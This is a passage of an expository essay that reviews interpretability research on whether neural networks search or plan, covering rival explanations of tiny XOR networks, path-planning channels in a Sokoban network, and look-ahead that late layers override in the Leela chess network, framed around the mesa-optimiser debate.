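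1. To explain a network's behaviour, a researcher proposes an algorithm and says which activations correspond to which of its steps.
2. Researchers accept the explanation if it passes certain tests, which compare the algorithm with the network both in normal operation and after interventions.
3. Incompatible explanations can pass the same tests perfectly.
4. One of these explanations might describe a search and another a set of rules.
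5. So passing the tests doesn't establish that the network searches.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested the third premise on networks small enough for a computer to try an enormous number of possible explanations. The first example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR works out "A or B" and "A and B", then outputs 1 if the first is true and the second false. Another works out "A but not B" and "B but not A", then outputs 1 if either is true.

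The main test of such an explanation is an *interchange intervention*. If the claim is that certain activations hold "A and B", a researcher can run the network on (1, 1) but replace those activations with the ones from a run on (0, 1), where "A and B" is false. According to the first algorithm, the output should change from 0 to 1. The share of such predictions that are correct is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

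Méloux and colleagues tried just two algorithms on their network and found 159 ways of matching them to its neurons with perfect accuracy, including matches for both algorithms. They also worked in the other direction, first looking for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, then for what the neurons in them might be doing. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

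Even a single neuron can be interpreted as computing different functions. Suppose its activation is 0 for the input (0, 0), 0.5 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 1 for (1, 1). The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.25 as true, but AND if we count only those above 0.75.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had just one explanation when the search started from circuits, and fewer than 2% did when it started from algorithms. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four functions.

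These results establish the third premise for tiny networks. They support the fourth less well, because all the rival explanations were arrangements of logic gates and none was a search. XOR is also an unusual task because, apart from added noise, it has only four possible inputs. Two explanations that match on those four have few other inputs on which they could differ, whereas a maze network can be tested on any number of new mazes. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

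Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, reached a more extreme conclusion by allowing more flexible matches. An algorithm's variable need not sit in particular neurons, so researchers often transform the activations first and look for the variable in the result. Usually they allow only linear transformations, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues allowed any transformation that can be reversed, and proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

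- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The assumptions suggest why this works. The activations still contain the whole input, so a powerful enough transformation can compute what the algorithm would output after an intervention. Since every output can be produced by some activations, the transformation can then supply ones that make the network produce that output. So the algorithm is attributed to the network even though the transformation is computing it.

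Researchers can find such transformations in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that checks the order in which names appear, using the kind of name-completion task that researchers had given to GPT-2 small. With flexible transformations, the algorithm matched untrained Pythia language models with 100% accuracy, even though untrained models can't do the task. On a simpler task, comparing pairs of numbers, flexible transformations scored over 80% on an untrained network. However, one algorithm for that task never got far above 50%, which the researchers attributed to a transformation with too little capacity.

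The obvious reply is to restrict the transformations. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear ones, the match with a 410-million-parameter model was poor at first and improved roughly as the model learned the task, as it should in a good test. But they admit that they can't justify the restriction in general, and even the linear match sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy. There is also good evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, so a linear test could miss a real search.

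Another reply is to demand predictions about new inputs. The flexible transformations did well on ordinary test sentences but failed when the names in the test differed from those used to fit them. This encouraging result suggests that a transformation that has merely memorised the answers will fail on unfamiliar inputs, which is a strong reason to include breadth among the six findings. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect transformation exists, not that it will work on inputs that weren't used to find it.

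A third solution is to analyse the weights. A full account of an untrained language model's weights would show that it has no mechanism for tracking names, whatever a transformation can extract from its activations. Von Oswald and colleagues' comparison of trained weights with hand-set ones is persuasive because it also examines the weights directly. But a full account isn't feasible for large networks, and even people who know every weight can disagree about whether two networks run the same algorithm, as they have over networks that add numbers modulo 59.

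Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask that an explanation match the network at each intermediate step, not only in its outputs. This would exclude many explanations that merely reproduce the network's behaviour, but it can't always decide between rival explanations on its own. Interchange interventions already test intermediate steps, and Méloux and colleagues found rival explanations that passed those tests.

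In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying it. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether the internal representations of one network's variants resemble each other more than they resemble the second network's. If the two networks share an algorithm, there should be no consistent difference. They tried this on 600 small networks that use one of six known algorithms to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 once. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 across the four algorithms that sort the list, and 0.01 between these and the two that count.

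Such a method could compare a trained network with one built to search. A high score would be evidence that the trained network searches too, and this evidence wouldn't depend on guessing the right variables. But Sun and Toneva had to know which parts of a network were irrelevant to the task, and for a large planner, finding those parts may be almost as hard as finding the algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation need not be unique. If two explanations make the same predictions and support the same interventions, an engineer can use either. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether the maze agent will go round a new wall. It is less reassuring if a search and a set of rules both fit everything tested so far, because they are likely to predict different behaviour in the unfamiliar situations that make the question important.

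### Why failing to find an optimiser shows less

One well-tested example is enough to show that a network sometimes searches, but showing that it never does would require ruling out search in every part of the network, for every format the candidates could take and on every kind of input. NicholasKees and janus point out that experiments usually test a narrower claim than the one people care about. For example, researchers may want to know whether a network generates candidates, but test only whether it generates them in a form that a linear probe can read.

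Suppose, for illustration, that a method detects 30% of searches and wrongly reports a search in 5% of networks that have none. Someone who initially thinks a network is 50% likely to contain a search should raise that to 86% after a positive result, but lower it only to 42% after a negative one. If the method detected 95% of searches with the same false positive rate, a negative result would lower the probability to 5%. A completely flexible transformation would report a search in every network, so a positive result would provide no evidence. Restricting the transformation makes positive results more informative but causes the method to miss more searches.

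A failure to find a search in a network is stronger evidence if the same tools do find one in a network that contains a search by design, such as TreeQN. Direct evidence that the network uses rules would be better still. Singh and colleagues replaced neurons in Othello-GPT with short decision trees, and the network still predicted legal moves. If rules like these accounted for nearly all of a network's choices, including on inputs where a search would choose differently, little of its behaviour would be left for a hidden search to explain.

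The verdict of "heuristic system" therefore needs its own evidence and can't be reached just because the other two verdicts fail. The requirements for a goal-directed agent allow for something like Demski's missile, which might predict outcomes without comparing several courses.

| Finding | Heuristic system | Non-agentic optimiser | Goal-directed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | May be present, but nothing compares them | Needed | Usual, but an agent could work back from its goal |
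| Consequences | Predictions, if any, don't guide the choice | Effects of its output on the world don't guide the choice | Needed |
| Common standard | No criterion for comparing options | Needed | Needed for outcomes, though a stored target is enough |
| Control | Learned rules account for the output | Scores decide the output | Expected outcomes decide the action |
| Editable goal | Possible, as in the corridor rule | Not needed, but strong support | Not needed, but strong support |
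| Breadth | Needed | Needed | Needed, including when actions have new effects |

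## A Sokoban network said to be an agentic optimiser

The maze network had part of an editable goal but showed no sign of comparing routes. A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban comes closer to meeting the six requirements. Researchers have worked out much of how it plans, and one team claims on that basis that agentic mesa-optimisers exist.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on a 10-by-10 grid with walls round the edge. A player who pushes each box straight to the nearest target will often block the path of another box.

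Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without giving them a model of the game or a planning procedure. Their best design, the DRC, is recurrent, so it keeps an internal state from one move to the next. Each of its three layers stores its state in 32 *channels*, which are grids of numbers laid out like the board. The network updates these grids with *kernels*, small blocks of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. One update can carry information only to neighbouring squares, but the network runs through all its layers three times before every move.

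After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of new levels. ATreeC, a relative of TreeQN with a tree search built in, solved 57%. When Guez and colleagues made the agent stand still at the start of harder levels, giving the network more time to process the same picture, it solved about 5% more of them. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own DRC and measured a gain of 4.7% when it stood still for six steps.

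Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour, and counted the use of extra thinking time as one sign of planning. But extra time could help both a network that compares several plans and one that uses learned rules to improve a single plan.

### Plans that probes can read

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for concluding that the network plans internally: it must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. They trained one probe to predict, for each square, the direction in which a box would next leave it, if one did, and another to predict how the agent would next enter it. Both did far better than probes trained on the picture of the board. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from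 boxes to targets.

The predictions also became more accurate while the agent stood still, as they should if the network was improving a plan. In some levels, routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In others, the network dropped a blocked route and formed a longer one.

Bush and colleagues then built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with the same choice for a box. By adding the probes' directions to the activations, they made the agent take the long route in 90–99% of the first set, depending on the layer, and push the box along the long route in 56–81% of the second. Random directions of similar size succeeded in 28–34% of the first set and 4–32% of the second. This is good evidence that the network acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples where a plan changed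 for the better. A rule for repairing blocked routes might produce the same changes.

Taufeeque and colleagues separated these questions by defining a plan as a sequence of future actions, which a network could have without searching. They found strong evidence of a plan. Their probe predicted over 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead. Editing the direction the probe read changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases on hard levels. The success rate was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, since the network tends not to follow edits that would get a box stuck.

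They found no search, though they reported this with low confidence. They did not find a stored value for each plan or several plans present at once. The extra time a level needed was also only weakly related to the number of positions A\* had to examine.

The agent sometimes walks in circles before touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. It has apparently learned to do this to give itself time to plan. The same study found that its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments in other levels, and that making it stand still for six steps removed about 75% of the early circles.

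### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without probes, because individual channels store it. They inspected all 96 channels and sorted them by hand:

| Channels | Number | What they mostly store |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one particular direction |
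| Agent movement | 10 | The same for the agent |
| Combined path | 29 | Planned movements in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Entity | 8 | Positions of targets, and sometimes of boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Nothing the researchers could identify |

The 59 channels for box movement, agent movement and combined paths are called *path channels*. Suppose a box stands in column 2 of a corridor and its target is in column 6. When the plan is complete, a channel for pushing boxes right is active in columns 2 to 5. The network builds up this pattern in stages.

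1. Kernels that respond to the picture start short pieces of path next to boxes and targets. In the corridor, columns 2 and 5 become active.
2. *Plan extension kernels* lengthen each piece. The piece at the box grows forwards into column 3, and the piece at the target grows backwards into column 4, so they meet. Other kernels let a path turn by passing activity from a channel for one direction to a channel for another. These are weaker, so paths tend to go straight until something stops them.
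3. Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels. The extension kernels carry these values back along the path and erase it, which lets an alternative grow.
4. If two paths leave the same square in different directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other until the stronger one wins.
5. The agent-movement channels take over the planned pushes and add the walk to the box. The next-action channels then pick out the move planned for the agent's present square.

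Leaving out the network's gates, which control how much each update changes, one can write the extension step for a channel $R$ that represents pushes to the right as

$$R(x) \leftarrow R(x) + w\,R(x-1) + w\,R(x+1) - b(x).$$

Here $x$ is the column, $w$ is the strength of the kernel and $b(x)$ is a penalty at walls and other places where a path must stop. The term $w\,R(x+1)$ lets a path grow backwards from a target when $R(x+1)$ is positive, and erases a path that runs into a wall when $R(x+1)$ is negative. The same weights can therefore both extend a plan and backtrack from a mistake.

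Suppose, as an invented example, that the channel for "right" has a value of 0.6 and the channel for "down" has a value of 0.5. At each update, each channel adds half its own value and subtracts half the other's. The values become 0.65 and 0.45, then 0.75 and 0.35, then 0.95 and 0.15. The gap doubles each time, so a small initial lead soon determines which direction is chosen.

This competition would be a problem if two boxes had to pass through the same square in different directions at different times. The network avoids this by keeping the later push in a separate long-term channel. After the first box has moved, the later push passes into a short-term channel, where the competition takes place.

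### Testing the account

To test whether the path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what some channels had carried over from the previous step, but let them recompute their values from the current picture. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

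They also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move. Edits to the box-movement channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe, a slight improvement given the margins of error of 2.1 and 2.5 points. The improvement was much larger for the agent-movement channels, where edits succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7%.

A test also supported the account of backtracking. The researchers looked for moments when part of a plan collapsed next to a negative value, then made that value positive. This stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower partly because competition between directions also produces negative values.

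The researchers also tested the network on much larger boards. The DRC's output stage only fits a 10-by-10 grid, so they replaced it with a small probe that agrees with the original on 77.9% of moves. The network then solved a winding 20-by-20 level but failed on 30-by-30 and 40-by-40 versions, because the activity in the path channels faded as the path grew. Based on this explanation, they strengthened the kernels that update the network's state, which let it solve the 40-by-40 level without retraining. The main text says they multiplied these weights by 1.4, but the appendix reports success with a factor of 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4.

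Four more networks, trained from different random seeds, also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most showed clear competition between directions. The algorithm is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But Taufeeque and colleagues labelled these channels with an automatic method that matched their hand-made labels only moderately well (an F1 score of 73.7%). They also compared the networks' structure without repeating the interventions.

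### The claim about mesa-optimisers

Taufeeque and colleagues say their work answers "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist. They accept von Oswald and colleagues' argument that transformers can optimise a regression loss, but say that this isn't agentic behaviour. They point instead to a planning process and a learned value function in the Sokoban network. The team's earlier post, *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), had already called the network a mesa-optimiser, and the new paper adds a mechanism.

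Part of this mechanism is a transition model. The extension kernels encode the square that a box or the agent will reach after a move, and the negative values rule out moves into walls. The network therefore represents consequences of its actions, and its actions depend on them. In examples from Bush and colleagues, the network also revises its plan when walls appear or disappear during a level, changing the consequences of its moves. Kenton and colleagues look for this kind of adaptation in an agent, although a few examples don't show how reliable it is. Since the kernels are fixed after training, the network would probably not adapt if each push started to move a box two squares.

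The comparison of paths is the most important new evidence, because the 2024 study had not found that the network represented several plans at once. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared in the channels, and one soon suppressed the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. So the network represents alternative routes and uses these connections to select one.

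The standard the network uses to choose a path is less clear. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to a Q function, which estimates the total future reward from an action in a given state. Targets produce positive values and obstacles produce negative ones. Both spread along the paths, and the network takes the path with the higher value. But each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a Q function should give a longer path a lower value, and the path activations don't do this. The network usually takes the shorter path only because that path usually connects first.

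To show this, they manually set the network's internal state to contain two unfinished paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both had two squares left to fill, the network selected the longer path, which had a stronger activation on arrival because it ended in a straight line. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter path had two, the network selected the shorter path.

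This doesn't rule out search. Breadth-first search extends all its routes one step at a time and returns the first to reach the goal. It finds the shortest route without comparing lengths, and the only objective it needs is a test for reaching the goal. The Sokoban network could similarly be searching for any open path from a box to a target. The bigger problem is that the strength of a path also depends on things unrelated to its quality. Some directions have a built-in advantage, and moving the agent by one square can change the choice of plan for no good reason.

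The network must also solve whole levels, and a good path for one box can stop the others from reaching their targets. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain what makes the network switch between boxes when it does, and they haven't identified anything that scores a complete solution and guides this choice. One of the network's outputs, used in training, estimates future reward. They think it probably counts the squares on the planned paths, but they don't show that it affects which path the network takes. If learned rules determine the order of the boxes, the network may search for paths but use heuristics for the hardest part of Sokoban.

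The 21 unlabelled channels could contain some of those rules. They probably store little of the long-term plan, because they were among the 37 channels whose erasure reduced performance by only 10.5%. But that test left their calculations from the current picture intact, so they could still influence the choice of move. The labels also don't fully describe the other channels. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was 66.4% for box-movement channels and 48.0% for combined-path channels, not far above the 40.2% for the unlabelled ones. Taufeeque and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, since their simple predictions leave out rejected plans and gradual changes.

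None of the reported experiments gives the network a new goal. The edits change a move or a route, and the stronger kernels help the network pursue its old goal on larger boards. Someone could edit the entity channels to mark an empty square as a target and see whether the agent pushes a box there. Even if it did, the edit might have changed only where the network registers the target, as with the cheese in the maze network. *Pacing Outside the Box* describes understanding and modifying the goals of mesa-optimisers as a longer-term aim.

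The claim that the network is agentic is better supported than the claim that it is an optimiser in the strict sense. The network chooses pushes because of where they lead, which is enough to make it a goal-directed agent within Sokoban. Whether it is a mesa-optimiser depends on whether a path's activation counts as an explicitly represented objective. Taufeeque and colleagues published the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, and there seem to be no published replies to its claim so far.

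### Search and Flint's criterion

Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the network's options are paths. The extension kernels evaluate these by testing whether they can connect, and competition between directions selects one. It is unclear whether the network has an objective in the definition's sense. If "an open path from this box to a target" is enough, the network counts as a mesa-optimiser. A stricter reading would require a score for how good each solution is, and nobody has found one that guides the network's choices.

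The broad reading also includes much simpler networks. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an account of the work that led to the Sokoban research, describes a network that finds the only route through a maze by filling in dead ends until nothing else is left. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but says its range of goals is too limited to be useful for studying more capable mesa-optimisers. The Sokoban network also chooses between two open routes.

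The network meets Flint's criterion more clearly. The system is the network together with the puzzle, and the target set contains the boards with every box on a target. The copy Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024 solved 99.3% of ordinary levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty ones, so the basin is large. It can't include every board, because no player can move a box out of a corner. The same team also trained a network without recurrence, which must plan afresh at every move. It solved 97.9% of ordinary levels and 59.4% of medium ones, so it also meets the criterion, with a smaller basin.

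One can also apply the criterion to the plan inside the DRC while the board stays the same. The DRC can recover from interference with its intermediate results, unlike the stack of attention layers that fits a line. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a poor plan on it, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. But if the target set contains only the shortest plans, the basin has gaps, because the network settled on the longer, 13-square path when it started with both paths two squares from completion.

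## Look-ahead and its override in a chess network

In the Sokoban network, editing the plan usually changed the agent's next move. But the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, can represent a winning line of play and still choose a different move.

Leela normally combines its network with an external search, but the studies discussed here examine only the *policy network*, which picks a move in a single forward pass. According to Jenner and colleagues, a bot that used only a Leela policy network reached ratings above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess, far above those of most amateurs but below those of the best human players.

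### A network trained to match a search

The policy network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own activations at every layer. To score a move, the output stage uses the activations of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. A second output, the value head, estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

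The training data came from an earlier version of Leela, which chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search. At each position, this search repeatedly follows the move $a$ with the highest score, which is

$$q_a + c\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}.$$

Here $q_a$ is the average result the search has found after that move, $p_a$ is the probability the policy network gives it, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $n$ is the total number of tries across all moves, and $c$ sets how much weight $p_a$ gets.

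Suppose $c = 1$, and the search has tried move A 15 times and move B once. A has a probability of 0.6 and an average result of 0.2, so it scores 0.35. B has a probability of only 0.1 but an average result of 0.3, so it scores 0.5, and the search tries B next. A good result can therefore make up for a low initial probability.

Leela's developers trained the policy network to predict the share of visits that each move received, by minimising

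$$-\sum_a \frac{n_a}{n}\,\log p_a.$$

This makes the network an amortised optimiser, which might have learned rules, look-ahead or both.

### Three experiments on the third move

Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where simple rules would probably fail. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solves but a much smaller network doesn't, and in which the opponent's reply is easy to predict. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move.

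The first experiment used activation patching. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that ruined the best move but hardly affected the smaller network's choice. They then copied the activations of one square at a time from the altered board into a run on the original, and measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. Patching layer 10 at the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The square of the first move and the altered square also mattered, as one would expect. Among the other 61 squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

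The second experiment cut a single connection. Attention head L12H12, in layer 12, often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the one number that controls this transfer to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers for each position. Setting the other 4,095 in the same head to zero together had a much smaller effect.

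Other heads attend to the squares that a knight, bishop or rook could reach. For example, when the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from passing on information from the square where the rook would land. This kind of intervention lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. This result suggests that the network computes what the piece would do on its new square, and so represents a consequence of the move.

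The third experiment used a probe trained to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. On its own this would be weak evidence of look-ahead, because the replies are forced and Leela solves every puzzle in the set, so any network that reliably plays these combinations might contain some information about how they continue. The patching and the cut connection show that Leela also uses this information.

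These results show that Leela looks ahead along one line of play in difficult positions. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines, which they would call search. Their puzzles are also unusual. In 83% of them, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The effects were weaker in the others.

### Longer lines and rival lines

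Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to later moves and found signs of look-ahead up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, which is the player's own fourth. The signs are weaker for later moves, and a probe predicting the seventh move's square did poorly, though better than one on a random network.

The effects also depend heavily on the type of position. The fifth move's square matters a lot if the opponent has just captured on the square the player moved to, but hardly at all if the fifth move recaptures on the square the opponent has just reached. L12H12 has a larger effect when the line ends in checkmate, while another head has a larger effect when it doesn't. Since the same patterns hold for the third, fifth and seventh moves, the network seems to reuse some of its mechanisms at different depths,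 as a general procedure would. But a general procedure shouldn't depend so much on which side captures on which square. Cruz says the experiments cannot settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

Cruz looked for a comparison of lines in 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each with its own follow-up, where Leela gave each first move a probability of about half. Disrupting the follow-up square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other. This shows that the network represents the continuation of more than one candidate, but it is weaker evidence that anything inside the network compares them. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to 1, so making one of two leading moves less likely will usually make the other more likely. L12H12 also seems to carry information along each line separately.

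Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar separation in a newer Leela network. They split its activations into thousands of simpler features and traced which ones affected each candidate move. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel, so Leela may work out several continuations side by side and combine them only in its final scores. That would meet the requirement for alternatives, but the final scores alone don't show a common standard.

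### Solutions that disappear

Even if look-ahead finds the right move, Leela may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used a method called the logit lens to read a provisional move from every layer. They switched off the later layers' contributions and passed the result to the usual output stage. The provisional moves generally get stronger with depth. In a tournament, a player using the second-to-last layer's moves reached a rating of 1,670, while the full network reached 2,268.

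In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. Using filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solves. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. The solution ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, and about half of these are mates in two. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3%, and Leela's top choice is a quiet move in 68.3%.

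The three experiments gave similar results on these puzzles, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. A test that compares the third move's square with random squares indicated look-ahead in 85.9% of the puzzles tested. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

Showing that look-ahead produced the intermediate solutions is harder. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first at the second-to-last layer. When they cut the connection in L12H12, the correct move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other connections in that head. Cutting a similar connection in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These are lower bounds, because the information can travel by other routes.

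Some of the other solutions may come from rules or luck. The middle layers' rankings of the moves have little to do with the final ranking, and a puzzle counts as forgotten if even one of those layers ranked the right move first. At the second-to-last layer, the right move ranked first in only 43.7% of forgotten puzzles. But luck in the middle layers can't explain most cases. The last layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. After the attention step, the right move ranked first in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, so in most of them the final feed-forward step moved it out of first place.

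The word "forgotten" can also overstate the change. The median probability of the correct move falls from about 26% at the second-to-last layer to 16% in the final output. That drop is often enough for another move to rank first, but the network seldom gave the correct move a very high probability even before the drop.

### Steering against safe play

The replaced moves suggested that the late layers favour safety. To measure this, Sandmann and colleagues borrowed terms such as king safety and threats from the handwritten evaluation in Stockfish 8, an older chess program. For each term $c$ and layer $\ell$, they calculated

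$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big],$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability the layer gives to move $m$, $s$ is the current position and $s_m$ is the position after the move. This is the average change in the term if one picks moves according to that layer. In ordinary games between chess programs, the early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

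They then steered the network the other way by adding a direction to the activations at the second-to-last layer that made Leela give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. They chose the direction and its strength without using the main set of forgotten puzzles. After they removed 53 puzzles that overlapped with the tuning set, steering recovered 71.7% of the rest. On 10,000 general puzzles, steering led the network to solve 519 new ones and fail 129 that it had solved before. Random directions had much less effect.

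Steering might work simply by making Leela play more captures and checks, which are often the answer to a puzzle. Sandmann and colleagues measured how closely each of 31 chess concepts tracked such moves. Steering Leela to give less weight to the opponent's threats worked better than that concept's link to captures and checks would predict, so playing more of these moves doesn't fully explain the result.

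With the same steering, Leela also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that it had not solved at any layer, where there was no earlier solution to restore. The steering therefore makes the network more likely to play risky moves in general, which helps in puzzles full of sacrifices. The recovery rate is good evidence that a preference for safety affects the final choice, but it doesn't show that this preference caused 71.7% of the failures.

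Lin and colleagues describe what may be a related failure in the newer network. White could give checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a more cautious pawn capture 35.8%. They suggest that features concerned with defence may have had too much influence, though this is only a single position.

### What training would have asked for

Leela learns to match a search, so the search might have preferred the safe moves too. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the original training search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, and visited that move most in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, training would have rewarded the solution. By the same measure of loss, the second-to-last layer was closer to the target than the final output was in 77.5% of the puzzles.

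The last layer is useful elsewhere. In the puzzles Leela solves, the second-to-last layer ranks the right move first only 76.7% of the time, and the final output is closer to the training target in over 90% of them. A preference for safety may therefore be a good rule for the positions in training, most of which don't call for a queen sacrifice, but a bad one here. The network has generalised badly, although its developers specified the right target.

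The full program largely makes up for this by searching. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which it plays the right first move, for each layer its policy can be taken from.

| Search budget (nodes) | Policy from the final layer | Policy from the second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

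When the search is limited to one node, the program plays the policy's top move. Because of the last layer, a larger search needs more computation to find the solution, but it can still find it. A network used without a search would not have this correction.

### An active component that doesn't decide

Leela can look two turns ahead, but in thousands of puzzles, including roughly 2,000 mates in two, it doesn't play the move its look-ahead supports. Its moves in those puzzles could therefore be mistaken for evidence that it can't look that far ahead, and the first three experiments alone could lead someone to predict the wrong moves.

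Look-ahead is less than a full search, but later layers could override a search in the same way, since they can outweigh whatever an earlier part of the network has found. Finding an optimising component and showing that it affects the output is therefore not enough to classify a network as an optimiser. In one forgotten mate in two, cutting the connection in L12H12 reduces the correct move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead is plainly active there, but another move has a higher probability even with the connection intact.

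This affects control more than the other five findings that would identify a search. A test of control has to include positions where the component disagrees with the network's other tendencies. Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solves, where look-ahead and the final choice agree. On current evidence, Leela is best described as a mixture in which look-ahead helps to decide some moves and learned preferences decide others. How often each happens in ordinary games is unknown, because both sets of puzzles are selected for difficulty.

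### Is the preference part of the evaluation?

One could reply that nothing is overridden. A good player who sees a queen sacrifice also weighs the risk, and may decline it if the calculation seems doubtful. On this view, look-ahead finds a line, the late layers estimate its risk, and the final scores are the network's evaluation of its options, so Leela would be a single evaluator that misjudges sacrifices.

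The two readings differ over what the penalty for risk depends on. Suppose the score of a move $m$ is

$$z(m) = F(m) - R(m),$$

where $F$ is the support from look-ahead and $R$ is the penalty. If $R$ is a separate rule, it depends only on the board and the move itself, for example on whether the move gives up a queen. If $R$ is part of an evaluation, it should also depend on where the line leads. A sacrifice that forces mate carries no risk, so its penalty should be close to zero, while one that works only if the opponent blunders should have a large penalty.

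The steering results fit both readings, because weakening $R$ would favour the sacrifice in either case. The value head gives some support to the second. Its average estimate of the chance of a win is only 21.6% in forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% in solved ones, so neither of the network's two outputs indicates a winning position. However, both outputs are computed from the same final layer, so if that layer suppresses the solution, this could also explain the value head's low estimate.

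Once the solution is played, the value head's average estimate of the chance of a win rises to 75.6%. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the solution above the one after Leela's own choice. This counts against the idea that Leela has safety as a goal in itself, since the riskier position gets the higher rating. But the error could still come from a poor evaluation of the sacrifice one move earlier, before it is played.

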